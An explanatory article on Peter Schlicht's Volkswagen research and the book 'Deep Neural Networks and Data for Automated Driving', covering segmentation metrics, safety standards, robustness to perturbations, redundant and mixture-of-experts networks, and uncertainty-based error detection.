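# Peter Schlicht's research and the book "Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving"

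## The book, the project behind it and Schlicht's connection to it

*Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), is an open-access Springer book about the software that interprets camera images in automated cars, and how to show that it is safe. It grew out of KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a publicly funded German research project. The contents page lists fifteen chapters, one long survey and fourteen technical studies. Peter Schlicht, then an AI researcher at Volkswagen, wrote none of them, though readers sometimes link them with him. He is connected to the book through earlier publications with all three editors and many of the chapter authors, and several chapters cite papers from those collaborations.

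### Reading a street scene pixel by pixel

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function with many layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the output of the one before. Engineers train it on example images paired with the correct answers rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to those answers. Nobody can tell from the parameters what the network will do with an image unlike those in its training set, which raises the question of whether it is safe.

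Semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, recurs throughout the book and Schlicht's papers. Schlicht wrote *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär et al., 2021) with Andreas Bär, Jonas Löhdefink and Tim Fingscheidt of the Technische Universität Braunschweig and his Volkswagen colleagues Nikhil Kapoor, Serin Varghese and Fabian Hüger. The article defines the task formally. Given an image x, the network computes a probability P(s | i, x) for each pixel i and each class s. Each pixel gets the class with the highest probability, and the labels together form a mask the size of the image.

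To score such a mask, researchers compare it with a correct one. For each class s they count the true positives TP(s), pixels that rightly carry the label; the false positives FP(s), pixels that carry it wrongly; and the false negatives FN(s), pixels that should carry it and do not. With N classes, the mean intersection over union (mIoU) is

mIoU = (1/N) · Σ TP(s) / (TP(s) + FP(s) + FN(s)), summed over all classes s.

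Suppose pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels, and the network labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly. Then TP is 800, FP is 100 and FN is 200, so the score for the class is 800/1,100, or about 73%. Averaging the scores over classes gives small classes equal weight with large ones. If pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels and the network misses them all but labels every other pixel correctly, 99% of its pixels are correct, but its score for pedestrians is zero.

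Bär and colleagues tested ICNet, a light network built for speed, on Cityscapes, a collection of 5,000 street scenes with a class label for every pixel. ICNet reached an mIoU of 67.26% on the validation images and processed about 19 or 26 images per second, depending on the graphics card.

A good mIoU is still weak evidence of safety. A pedestrian close to the camera fills far more pixels than one farther away, so missing the distant one barely changes the score. In the book's fourth chapter, Korbinian Hagn and Oliver Grau also point out that a single score for a whole dataset cannot distinguish a network that is mediocre on every image from one that is strong on half and weak on the rest. They therefore compute the score for each image and compare the distributions.

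### Malfunctions and limits

Two international standards each cover part of the safety problem for road vehicles. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system fails to do what its designers specified. For example, a cable may break, a memory cell may flip a bit, or a programmer's mistake may make a controller compute the wrong value. Engineers who follow this standard identify the hazards, rate how serious they are, and add ways to detect and handle faults.

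ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers cases where a car is dangerous even though everything works as designed, because the function has reached its limits or someone has misused it in a foreseeable way. In a typical case, a camera faces low sun. The sensor is intact and the processor runs the network correctly, but the output shows empty road where a person is standing.

Most errors of a perception network fall under the second standard. The first still applies, since a hardware fault can corrupt a network's stored parameters as easily as any other data, but classic fault detection will not catch a fault-free network overlooking a pedestrian. Both standards are also harder to apply to neural networks because conventional software can be checked against a specification, whereas nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The training images stand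 in for that specification, with whatever gaps they have. Stephan Scholz, Michael Mock and Fabian Hüger start their introduction to the book from the premise that the car industry cannot simply apply its established safety processes to machine learning.

### From project deliverable to book

The KI Absicherung project aimed to develop a stringent safety argument for the AI modules in highly automated cars. The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funded the project, and its 24 partners included companies, universities and research institutes. They brought together specialists in machine learning, functional safety and synthetic sensor data, which are computer-generated images for training and testing. The book overlaps most with the third subproject, whose members developed methods for finding and reducing the modules' inherent weaknesses.

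Scholz, of Volkswagen, led the project. Mock, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, was its scientific leader, and Hüger, also of Volkswagen, led part of it.

The idea for the book came from Fingscheidt, a professor in Braunschweig. In the preface, dated November 2021, he recalls seeing the first draft of a literature survey that Sebastian Houben was preparing with many of the project partners. He thought it was too good to remain a project deliverable and proposed making it the core of a book, followed by new contributions on specific topics. Houben joined him as an editor, as did Hanno Gottschalk, a mathematician at the University of Wuppertal, for his knowledge of uncertainty and safety. The editors also included several contributions from outside the project. The ministry paid for open access through the project, with further money from the universities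 of Wuppertal and Braunschweig.

Fingscheidt thanks Scholz, Mock and Hüger, and writes that the book would not have come about without their support. He also thanks Bär, who ran the editorial office and kept in touch with all the authors. Schlicht is not among the people he thanks.

### Schlicht at Volkswagen

The short biography printed with Bär and colleagues' article outlines Schlicht's career up to 2021. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Leipzig and spent two years as a researcher at the École Polytechnique Fédérale in Lausanne. In 2016 he joined Volkswagen Group Research in Wolfsburg as an "artificial intelligence (AI) architect", working on AI for automated driving. His stated interests are methods for monitoring, explaining and securing deep neural networks and for "robotizing" them, presumably a mistake for making them robust.

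Schlicht has published as a collaborator in industry. As of June 2024, his author page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Peter Schlicht*, lists two journal articles and 25 conference or workshop papers, published from 2018 to 2023, twelve of them in 2020. It also lists preprints, most of which duplicate these papers. The csauthors.net page *Peter Schlicht* gives a higher count of "at least 36 papers" because it includes preprints and counts some papers in both preprint and published form.

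The two earliest papers, from 2018, are about training a network on several machines without pooling the data. From 2019 on, the subjects are close to the book's: deliberate attacks on segmentation networks, detecting those networks' errors, compressing images for exchange between vehicles, and the choice between overlooking people and raising false alarms. The latest paper, from 2023, is about using public opinion to decide what an AI should perceive. Schlicht wrote it with Robin Chan, Radin Dardashti, Meike Osinski, Matthias Rottmann, Dominik Brüggemann, Cilia Rücker, Hüger, Nikol Rummel and Gottschalk.

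Schlicht wrote all 27 papers with co-authors. Hüger, who is also a Volkswagen researcher, co-authored 24 of them, Fingscheidt 13, Bär nine, Rottmann seven, Gottschalk six and Chan five. Most of the work involved two academic groups, Fingscheidt's in Braunschweig and Gottschalk and Rottmann's in Wuppertal. Both groups later supplied editors and authors for the book. Houben, the book's third editor, co-authored one paper with Schlicht, a 2021 study by Julia Rosenzweig and colleagues on testing with simulated images.

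### Who wrote the chapters

The table sets the contents page of the book beside Schlicht's co-authors as dblp records them.

| No. | Chapter | Authors | Schlicht's co-authors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect, Understand, Overcome (the survey) | Houben and 40 others | 17, including Houben, Fingscheidt, Bär and Rottmann |
| 2 | Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …? (on proving better-than-human driving) | Gottschalk, Rottmann, Saltagic | Gottschalk, Rottmann |
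| 3 | Analysis and Comparison of Datasets by Leveraging Data Distributions in Latent Spaces | Stage, Ries, Langner, Otten, Sax | none |
| 4 | Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation | Hagn, Grau | none |
| 5 | Improved DNN Robustness by Multi-task Training with an Auxiliary Self-Supervised Task | Klingner, Fingscheidt | both |
| 6 | Improving Transferability of Generated Universal Adversarial Perturbations | Hashemi, Bär, Mozaffari, Fingscheidt | Bär, Fingscheidt |
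| 7 | Invertible Neural Networks for Understanding Semantics of Invariances of CNN Representations | Rombach, Esser, Blattmann, Ommer | none |
| 8 | Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation | Küppers, Haselhoff, Kronenberger, Schneider | none |
| 9 | Uncertainty Quantification for Object Detection | Riedlinger, Schubert, Kahl, Rottmann | Rottmann |
| 10 | Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation | Chan, Uhlemeyer, Rottmann, Gottschalk | Chan, Rottmann, Gottschalk |
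| 11 | Evaluating Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Network Aggregation | Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider, Weber | all three |
| 12 | Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions | Burton, Hellert, Hüger, Mock, Rohatschek | Hüger |
| 13 | A Variational Deep Synthesis Approach for Perception Validation | Grau, Hagn, Sha | none |
| 14 | The Good and the Bad | Gannamaneni, Akila, Heinzemann, Woehrle | Akila |
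| 15 | Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness | Varghese, Hümmer, Bär, Hüger, Fingscheidt | Varghese, Bär, Hüger, Fingscheidt |

Nine of the fourteen technical chapters have at least one author who had also published with Schlicht. Fingscheidt and colleagues sort these chapters into four areas. Every chapter on robustness (5, 6, 11 and 15) has such an author. In the group on uncertainty and interpretability (7, 8 and 9), Rottmann is the only such author. Some of the remaining chapters, on data (2, 3, 4 and 10) and safety (12, 13 and 14), have one too.

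Svetlana Pavlitskaya, Christian Hubschneider and Michael Weber wrote chapter 11 without Schlicht. It covers the same kind of network as a 2020 workshop paper they wrote with Ruby Moritz, Hüger, Schlicht and J. Marius Zöllner.

### Which of his papers the book cites

The reference lists of the first six chapters contain 21 entries for twelve different papers that Schlicht co-wrote. The survey cites eight of the papers, chapter 2 three, chapter 3 two, chapter 4 none, chapter 5 five and chapter 6 three. A 2019 paper on redundant networks by Bär, Hüger, Schlicht and Fingscheidt appears in four of the six lists, more than any other. Its 2020 successor, by Bär, Marvin Klingner, Varghese, Hüger, Schlicht and Fingscheidt, appears in three.

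Half of the twelve deal with attacks on networks or with their robustness. The others cover image compression, the mismatch between training data and real road conditions, the detection of wrong predictions, the stability of predictions from one video frame to the next, testing on simulated images, and a general safety strategy by Timo Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger.

In 17 of the 21 cases, the citing chapter shares at least one author with the cited paper, so the authors were largely citing their own earlier work, as researchers do when they continue a line of study. Eight entries are also a small share of the survey's bibliography, which fills more than 25 pages. The count is good evidence that Schlicht belonged to the group of researchers behind the book, but much weaker evidence that his papers influenced the field beyond that group.

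The other four entries come from authors who did not help write the paper they cite. Two are in chapter 3, where Hanno Stage and his co-authors cite the safety strategy and a paper by Löhdefink and colleagues on estimating how far new images differ from the training data, which is also the chapter's subject. Klingner and Fingscheidt cite a systematic scheme for constructing attacks by Felix Assion, Schlicht and colleagues.

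The fourth is the 2019 paper on redundant networks, which Gottschalk, Rottmann and Maida Saltagic cite in the outlook of the second chapter as a possible aid in testing networks on recordings that nobody has labelled by hand. In the same passage, they cite a paper on detecting wrong predictions that Rottmann had written with Schlicht and others. Elsewhere in the outlook, when discussing testing with synthetic data, they cite the study by Rosenzweig and colleagues, which Rottmann and Schlicht also co-wrote.

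## Robustness: redundant, combined and compressed networks

Robustness is a network's ability to keep its performance when something disturbs its input, whether an ordinary problem such as sensor noise, fog or a dirty lens, or a deliberate attack. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the network give a wrong output. Some perturbations work on only one image, while universal ones work on many. Bär and colleagues measure an attack's effect by dividing a network's mIoU on attacked images by its mIoU on clean ones, so 100% means the attack had no effect.

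They also report a comparison of architectures by Arnab and others. Networks with residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, were often more robust, and light networks were almost as robust as heavy ones. But all of them were vulnerable, so Schlicht and his co-authors tried adding more networks or changing the training. Chapters of the book cover the same ideas.

### Three networks and a vote

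In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Hüger, Schlicht and Fingscheidt (2019) proposed running three networks side by side: a teacher and a student that stay fixed, and a second student that keeps adapting. Both students learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs. An attacker with copies of the fixed networks can compute perturbations against them, but the adapting student will have changed in the meantime.

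Its training includes an inverse feature matching loss. A loss is a quantity that training minimizes, and a feature matching loss makes the internal activations of two networks more alike. The inverse version makes them differ, so that a perturbation that fools one network is less likely to fool the other.

On Cityscapes street scenes, with perturbations computed against the fixed student, the method raised the mIoU ratio from about 35% to about 80%. A network that scores 60% on clean images would then score 48% under attack instead of 21%. This result applies to an attacker who knows only the fixed models. An attacker who could also observe the adapting student would be harder to defend against.

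Bär, Klingner, Varghese, Hüger, Schlicht and Fingscheidt extended the method in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (2020). They let the strength of the inverse loss vary from layer to layer and added majority voting to detect and correct errors. If one of the three networks labels a pixel "road" and the other two label it "pedestrian", the final label is "pedestrian". On Cityscapes, they report an advantage of more than 20 percentage points in mIoU for the adapting student.

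A vote can correct an error only when most of the networks are right, so its value depends on how often they are wrong on the same input.

### Why redundant networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic study joint failure in the book's second chapter, starting with the problem of testing. They estimate that human drivers in Germany covered at least 250 million kilometres in 2019 for each death they caused. To show that a car's chance of a fatal error per kilometre is below a tolerated value p, engineers need at least −ln(α)/p test kilometres, even if no fatal accident happens, where α is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. At α = 5%, the test must cover about three times the tolerated distance between fatal accidents, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

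Under their most favourable assumptions, this takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Redundancy seems to reduce the number of images needed to show that a system is safe enough. If two networks fail independently and an accident requires both to fail, each network only has to meet a failure rate equal to the square root of the tolerated accident rate. The three authors calculate that this would reduce the number of images from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million.

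The saving disappears quickly when the errors are correlated. To measure this, the authors set a variable to 1 when a network errs and to 0 when it does not, and compute the correlation ρ between the variables of two networks. If both networks have the same error rate p, the rate at which they fail together is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

Suppose each network misses 1 object in 1,000. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss the same object once in a million cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the joint rate is 0.000001 + 0.3 × 0.000999, or about 1 in 3,300. The second network then misses about 30% of the objects the first one misses, so adding it reduces missed objects by a factor of about three instead of a thousand.

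Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the number of test images needed back to about 37 billion. Engineers would also have to demonstrate that the correlation is low enough, which takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation for small networks that classify handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and tiny photographs (CIFAR10). They trained pairs of networks, varying the training images, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. The correlation was about 0.71 on the letters and 0.74 on the photographs when the two networks shared training images, and fell to 0.58 and 0.65 when they used separate ones. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. On the images where the two networks were most certain, the correlation was close to 1, so when one was confidently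 wrong, the other nearly always was too.

They also tried to reduce the correlation by adding a training penalty when networks made the same mistake. On the letters, a strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined prediction by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

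Different sensors should help more, because a scene that is difficult for a camera may be easy for radar. To simulate different sensors, the authors rotated 3D models of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. The mean correlation was about 0.25. At least one network was right in 97% of cases, while each alone was right in 70% to 82%. They estimated that correlations like these would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

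These are toy experiments, as the authors acknowledge. Views of one digit from five angles differ less than a camera image differs from a radar signal. The networks also got roughly a tenth of the letters wrong, and errors as rare as 1 in 1,000 may be more or less correlated than these. Earlier, Berk and colleagues (2017) modelled several sensors whose majority vote fails when more than half of them err, and found that testing reliability on the road is feasible if the errors are only weakly dependent.

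None of this contradicts the results of Schlicht and his co-authors, who measured resistance to attacks, not the correlation of everyday errors. Their inverse loss has a similar aim to the chapter's penalty. But using three networks and a vote does not justify multiplying their error rates in a safety argument. Engineers would first have to measure how often the networks fail together.

### Experts for different roads

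A mixture of experts trains several networks on different kinds of scene and adds a small gating network that weights their outputs for each image, rather than weighting them equally. In *Using Mixture of Expert Models to Gain Insights into Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider, Weber, Moritz, Hüger, Schlicht and Zöllner (2020) wanted a system that performs as well as a single network and gives engineers some insight into its decisions.

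They used A2D2, Audi's collection of labelled driving images, and sorted 31,283 of its images by hand into highway, urban and ambiguous scenes. They trained one expert on 6,132 highway images and the other on 6,132 urban images. Both experts have the same architecture, a full-resolution residual network (FRRN). The gate takes features from inside the two experts and computes a weight for each, and the system adds the weighted outputs. In the best version, another layer processes the sum. As a baseline, they trained a single FRRN on both sets of images.

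In chapter 11, Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and Weber repeated the experiment with all 38 classes of A2D2, a harder task than the earlier paper's, which had merged them into 11. They also added a second architecture, DeepLabv3+, and compared the mixture with an ensemble, which combines the experts by a fixed rule such as averaging. The table gives the mIoU in per cent over all three types of road.

| Model | 2020 paper: FRRN, 11 classes | Chapter: FRRN, 38 classes | Chapter: DeepLabv3+, 38 classes |
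|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline network | 77.1 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| Highway expert alone | 47.6 | 22.7 | 15.4 |
| Urban expert alone | 72.7 | 47.2 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble (better of two rules) | not tested | 43.9 | 31.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 75.6 | 48.3 | 35.8 |

The scores in the chapter are much lower because many of the 38 classes are rare and mIoU weights all classes equally. The mixture scores slightly below the baseline in the 2020 paper and slightly above it in the chapter. With FRRN, this higher score is weak evidence that the mixture is better, because the gate design was chosen by its score on the test images. Two of the four designs only equalled the baseline with FRRN, though all four beat it with DeepLabv3+. The mixture also contains two full networks, while the baseline has one.

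The advantage over the ensemble is clearer. The gate recognised the type of road well. With DeepLabv3+, it gave the highway expert an average weight of 0.8 on highways and the urban expert 0.96 in towns. The ensemble's fixed rule cannot shift weight this way, so the unsuitable expert worsens the result.

Ambiguous roads are a better test of robustness because neither expert had trained on them. In the 2020 paper, the mixture scored 64.0% on these roads, below both the baseline (69.7%) and the urban expert alone (65.2%). In the chapter, it scored above the baseline with FRRN (44.5% against 41.5%) but below it with DeepLabv3+ (33.9% against 36.4%). The experiments therefore do not show that a mixture performs better on unfamiliar scenes.

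To gain insight into the mixture's decisions, Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared the labels that the two experts and the mixture gave to each pixel. In urban scenes, all three labels matched for 72% of the pixels, and for nearly all the rest the mixture's label matched the urban expert's. They called a pixel critical if the mixture assigned it a class that neither expert had. Such pixels were extremely rare with the best gate in the 2020 paper. With the corresponding gate in the chapter, they made up between 0.17% and 0.82% of the pixels, depending on the road and the architecture. They tended to lie in blurred or overexposed areas, as one would expect. However, the chapter relies on visual inspection of these maps and does not report how often critical pixels were wrong.

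The authors also tried to save computation by letting the experts share their early layers. This lowered the mixture's score on the mixed roads from 48.3% to 46.2% with FRRN and from 35.8% to 26.7% with DeepLabv3+. They suspect that the experts were no longer specialised enough.

### Training one network to withstand disturbance

Running several networks multiplies the computing load, which matters in a car. The alternative is to make a single network more robust during training. The usual method is data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the training images, such as blurred or noisy ones.

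In *A Self-Supervised Feature Map Augmentation (FMA) Loss and Combined Augmentations Finetuning* (2020), Kapoor, Schlicht and colleagues finetuned trained networks with a loss based on feature maps, the grids of values that a layer computes from an image. The loss penalises the network when distorting an image changes its feature maps. It is self-supervised because comparing the clean and distorted versions needs no human labels. The researchers combined several kinds of distortion so that one network would learn to withstand them all. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Both datasets test image classification, so the results don't show whether the method also works for segmentation.

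In chapter 15, Varghese, Christoph Hümmer, Bär, Hüger and Fingscheidt worked on segmentation directly and also aimed to make the network smaller. They trained for robustness and compression at once, because compression can hurt robustness and earlier studies of attacks had found a trade-off between the two.

Their method first distorts each training image. Three parallel branches each apply four randomly drawn alterations from a list of eight, including changes of colour, contrast and sharpness, Gaussian blur and spatter. The method mixes the results in random proportions and blends them with the clean image. The network then processes the clean image and the distorted versions, and training minimises

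J = J_CE + λ · J_JSD.

J_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting wrong labels on the clean image. J_JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the network's prediction for each version of the image is from the average prediction over all versions. It is zero when the distortions don't change the predictions, and the factor λ sets its weight. This loss compares the class probabilities at the network's output, whereas Kapoor, Schlicht and colleagues compared features inside the network.

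The method compresses the network during the same training. Pruning removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, some in each pass through the data, so that the remaining weights can adjust. Quantisation stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced levels, which needs 8 bits instead of the usual 32. If the weights in one part of the network range from −1 to 1, the levels are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart. The method rounds the weights at every training step, so the network learns to work with the rounding errors.

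Varghese and colleagues trained and tested DeepLabv3+ on two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes (2,975 training and 441 test images) and a simulated dataset (4,257 training and 387 test images). Their baseline was the same network without augmentation or compression. For the test, they applied three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, none of which had been used in training.

They report that the compressed network became more robust, including to these new disturbances. The result is stronger evidence of robustness to noise than to blur, because the training list already contained Gaussian blur. Both groups of disturbances also alter the whole image, so the test provides little evidence about local problems such as a dirty patch on the lens.

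### Robustness research since the book

Newer architectures have since overtaken the ones behind the numbers above. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition with simulated street scenes, in which rain, snow, fog and unfamiliar objects appeared only in the test images. The organisers' baseline, a DeepLabv3+ network of the type used in the book, reached an mIoU of 36.9%, and the best entry on that measure reached 64.5%. The ranking, however, depended on how well an entry flagged unfamiliar objects. The winning team trained with artificial bad weather and combined the predictions of three different networks by majority vote on each pixel. The runners-up tried fusing different networks, found the results disappointing, and averaged several outputs of one network instead.

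Many of the stronger entries used transformers, an architecture that relates distant parts of an image to one another. In *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers*, Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues (2024), of Volkswagen and NVIDIA, describe these networks as impressively robust to blur and noise. To improve them further, they propose disturbing the network's internal features during training, which requires little extra computation.

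Pavlitskaya, now publishing as Pavlitska, has continued the work on mixtures. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) studied how well they resist attacks in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (September 2025), Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues presented mixtures as an efficient alternative to ensembles for estimating how uncertain a prediction is. By then, segmentation networks had become much harder to disturb, but researchers were still looking for reliable ways to detect their errors.

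## Uncertainty: detecting when a network is wrong

An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies a prediction and indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Papers on such estimates often give safety as their motivation. Vincent Aravantinos and Peter Schlicht (2020) object in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that these papers seldom explain how the estimates would make a car safer. They argue that an uncertainty estimate supports safety by revealing faults, and that engineers should judge it by how many it reveals.

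### Why networks are overconfident

A network that classifies images computes a score a_c for each class c. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

v_c = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(a_k), summed over all classes k.

If the scores for pedestrian, pole and road are 4, 2 and 0, the softmax values are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The simplest uncertainty estimate is 1 minus the largest value, here 13.3%. Other estimates use the gap between the two largest values or the spread over all classes.

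These values look like probabilities, but training doesn't make them realistic. Each training label assigns 100% to the correct class, even where a person would hesitate, so the network learns to push its largest value towards 100%.

One remedy is calibration, which adjusts the values after training. A simple form, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, the values in the example become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The predicted class stays the same, but the network's confidence is lower. Another remedy is to run the network several times, switching off different connections at random (dropout), and average the results. This takes extra computing time.

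### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Aravantinos and Schlicht start from how safety engineers work. Safety is a property of the whole car, so a neural network cannot be "safe" on its own. Where engineers cannot make a part reliable enough in advance, they add a safety mechanism to handle its faults in operation. They must list the faults that matter, find a way to detect each one, and decide how the car should react.

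The list of faults must be specific. "Overlooks a pedestrian" and "mistakes a car for a pedestrian" are different faults, and an error in an object's orientation may matter only above a certain angle. But each fault is either present or absent, so an uncertainty of 0.37 is useful for fault detection only when compared with a threshold.

One difficulty is that engineers mostly use such mechanisms against random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state produces the same failure, and engineers are expected to fix it once they find it. A neural network is software, yet Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that its errors resemble random ones. If a pedestrian moves slightly in the image, the network may miss them, and nobody can predict which small shift will have this effect. Hardware failures also appear random because of incomplete knowledge,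 since nobody knows the state of every atom in a chip.

This is a good reason to monitor networks in operation, but it doesn't justify treating their errors as independent. A network repeats its error on an identical image and may well repeat it on the next frames of the same scene.

The two authors also consider how to check whether an uncertainty estimate is "realistic", which is hard because there is no correct value to compare it with. Statisticians would repeat the experiment, but the same network gives the same answer every time. Sampling altered versions of the network produces a range of answers, but the range may not reflect the real uncertainty. People could mark how unsure they are about an object's edges, but this would not capture what the network failed to learn.

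Aravantinos and Schlicht find it most promising to set a threshold on the uncertainty estimate and measure the share of faults it detects. This share is the estimate's diagnostic coverage, a term from ISO 26262.

### Coverage and false alarms

Suppose a network misses 200 pedestrians in a test set. Engineers flag every image region with an uncertainty above 0.5, which catches 150 of the missed pedestrians. The diagnostic coverage is 150/200, or 75%. The threshold also flags 400 of the 20,000 regions where the network made no mistake.

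If they lower the threshold to 0.3, the detector catches 180 pedestrians and coverage rises to 90%, but it now flags 3,000 of the correct regions. That is 30 more pedestrians and 2,600 more false alarms than before. The share of alarms that are genuine falls from more than one in four to about one in 18. A car that braked at every alarm would be a danger to the traffic behind it. Coverage alone does not reveal this problem, since a detector that flags everything has 100% coverage, so a useful requirement also has to limit false alarms.

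Coverage also depends on the test set. If the set contains no pedestrians carrying umbrellas at night, the test doesn't measure what share of them the detector would catch. The network may also be confidently wrong about them, because its training images probably lacked them too. Aravantinos and Schlicht write that counting detected and undetected faults is enough, but this holds only if the test set resembles the roads where the car will drive.

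A yes-or-no signal also discards information that a car's planning software could use. The car might slow down a little if there is a 10% chance that someone is standing behind a parked van, but it should brake if the chance is 90%. The paper acknowledges that robotics needs probabilities to combine sensor data and predict behaviour, and it restricts its argument to safety. But the decision to slow down or brake also affects safety, so the two uses are hard to separate. Planning also depends on whether the probabilities are accurate, so that someone is there in about one in ten of the cases given a 10% chance.

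### Recognising false segments

Schlicht had already helped develop a detector of the kind the 2020 paper calls for. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling, Hack, Chan, Hüger, Schlicht and Gottschalk (2018) predict whether a segment is false. A segment is a connected group of pixels that the network has assigned to the same class. It is false if it does not overlap any real object of that class. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2020) published the conference version under the same title.

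The method needs only the network's softmax output. For each pixel it computes two measures of uncertainty, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. One is the entropy, which is highest when all q classes are equally probable:

E = −(1/log q) · Σ v_c log v_c, summed over all classes c.

The other is 1 minus the gap between the two largest probabilities. The method averages both measures separately over the segment's interior and its boundary, because boundary pixels are nearly always uncertain. It also uses the segment's size, the ratio of its area to its boundary, and the class probabilities. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines these inputs into a probability that the segment is false. The researchers call this step meta classification because it classifies the network's classifications.

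They tested it on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes with two versions of DeepLabv3+, a strong one (Xception65) and a faster but weaker one (MobilenetV2). AUROC in the table is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen false segment as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU of the segmentation network | 79.7% | 61.9% |
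| Predicted segments | 45,194 | 42,261 |
| False segments among them | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| False segments detected | 6,851 (60%) | 14,976 (85%) |
| Accuracy, all inputs | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy, entropy only | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, always giving the commoner answer | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| AUROC, all inputs | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| AUROC, entropy only | 77.9% | 76.7% |

The fourth row shows the diagnostic coverage for false segments. It is much higher for the weaker network, but the accuracies imply that the detector also wrongly flagged about 25% of that network's correct segments, compared with about 11% for the stronger one. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is almost the same for both. Most of the difference in coverage therefore comes from where the threshold lies, as in the pedestrian example.

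Combining several measures clearly works better than using entropy alone. It also raised the AUROC for brain scans from about 87% to 92%. However, the test for a correct segment is lenient, since a single overlapping pixel is enough. Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues later extended the method with information from neighbouring segments.

### Finding overlooked people

Meta classification can assess only segments that the network has predicted. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no pedestrian segment to check, so the method's coverage of false segments does not measure how often the network misses pedestrians.

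Rottmann, Maag, Chan, Hüger, Schlicht and Gottschalk (2019), in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, address this by changing how the network's probabilities become labels. The usual rule picks the most probable class, which favours common classes. The maximum likelihood rule instead divides each probability by how often the class occurs at that position in the training images, then picks the class with the largest ratio. Suppose the network gives a pixel an 80% probability of being road and 10% of being human, and that position is road in 60% of the training images and human in 1%. The ratios are 1.3 and 10, so the rule labels the pixel as human.

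On Cityscapes, the maximum likelihood rule overlooked fewer people than the usual rule with both networks, but the segments it labeled as human were less precise. The researchers suggest using it as a warning map of where the usual rule might have missed someone. Engineers could also assign numbers to how serious each kind of mistake is, but the researchers note that doing so explicitly can raise ethical problems.

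*MetaFusion* (2019), by Chan, Rottmann, Hüger, Schlicht and Gottschalk, uses the maximum likelihood rule to find additional segments of rare classes, then meta classification to decide which to discard as false alarms.

### Three approaches in the book

Three chapters of the book deal with the related problems of making confidence values accurate, recognising false detections, and noticing objects the network was never trained to identify.

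Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, study calibration, mainly for networks that draw a box around each object and attach a confidence value. Such a network is well calibrated if, of 100 detections with a confidence of 80%, about 80 are correct. To measure the deviation, the authors sort N detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin m with the precision, the share of detections that are correct. If bin m holds N_m detections, the expected calibration error is

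Σ (N_m/N) · |precision(m) − confidence(m)|, summed over all bins m.

For example, if half the detections have 90% confidence and 75% precision, and the other half have 50% confidence and 45% precision, the error is 10%.

On Cityscapes, a Mask R-CNN detector had an error of 10.8%. It was overconfident about pedestrians at every confidence level, and the error grew towards the edges of the image. Logistic calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve to the confidence values, reduced the overall error to 3.3%. For these figures, a detection was correct if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the real one. With a stricter limit of 0.75, calibration reduced the error from 29.5% to 4.4%.

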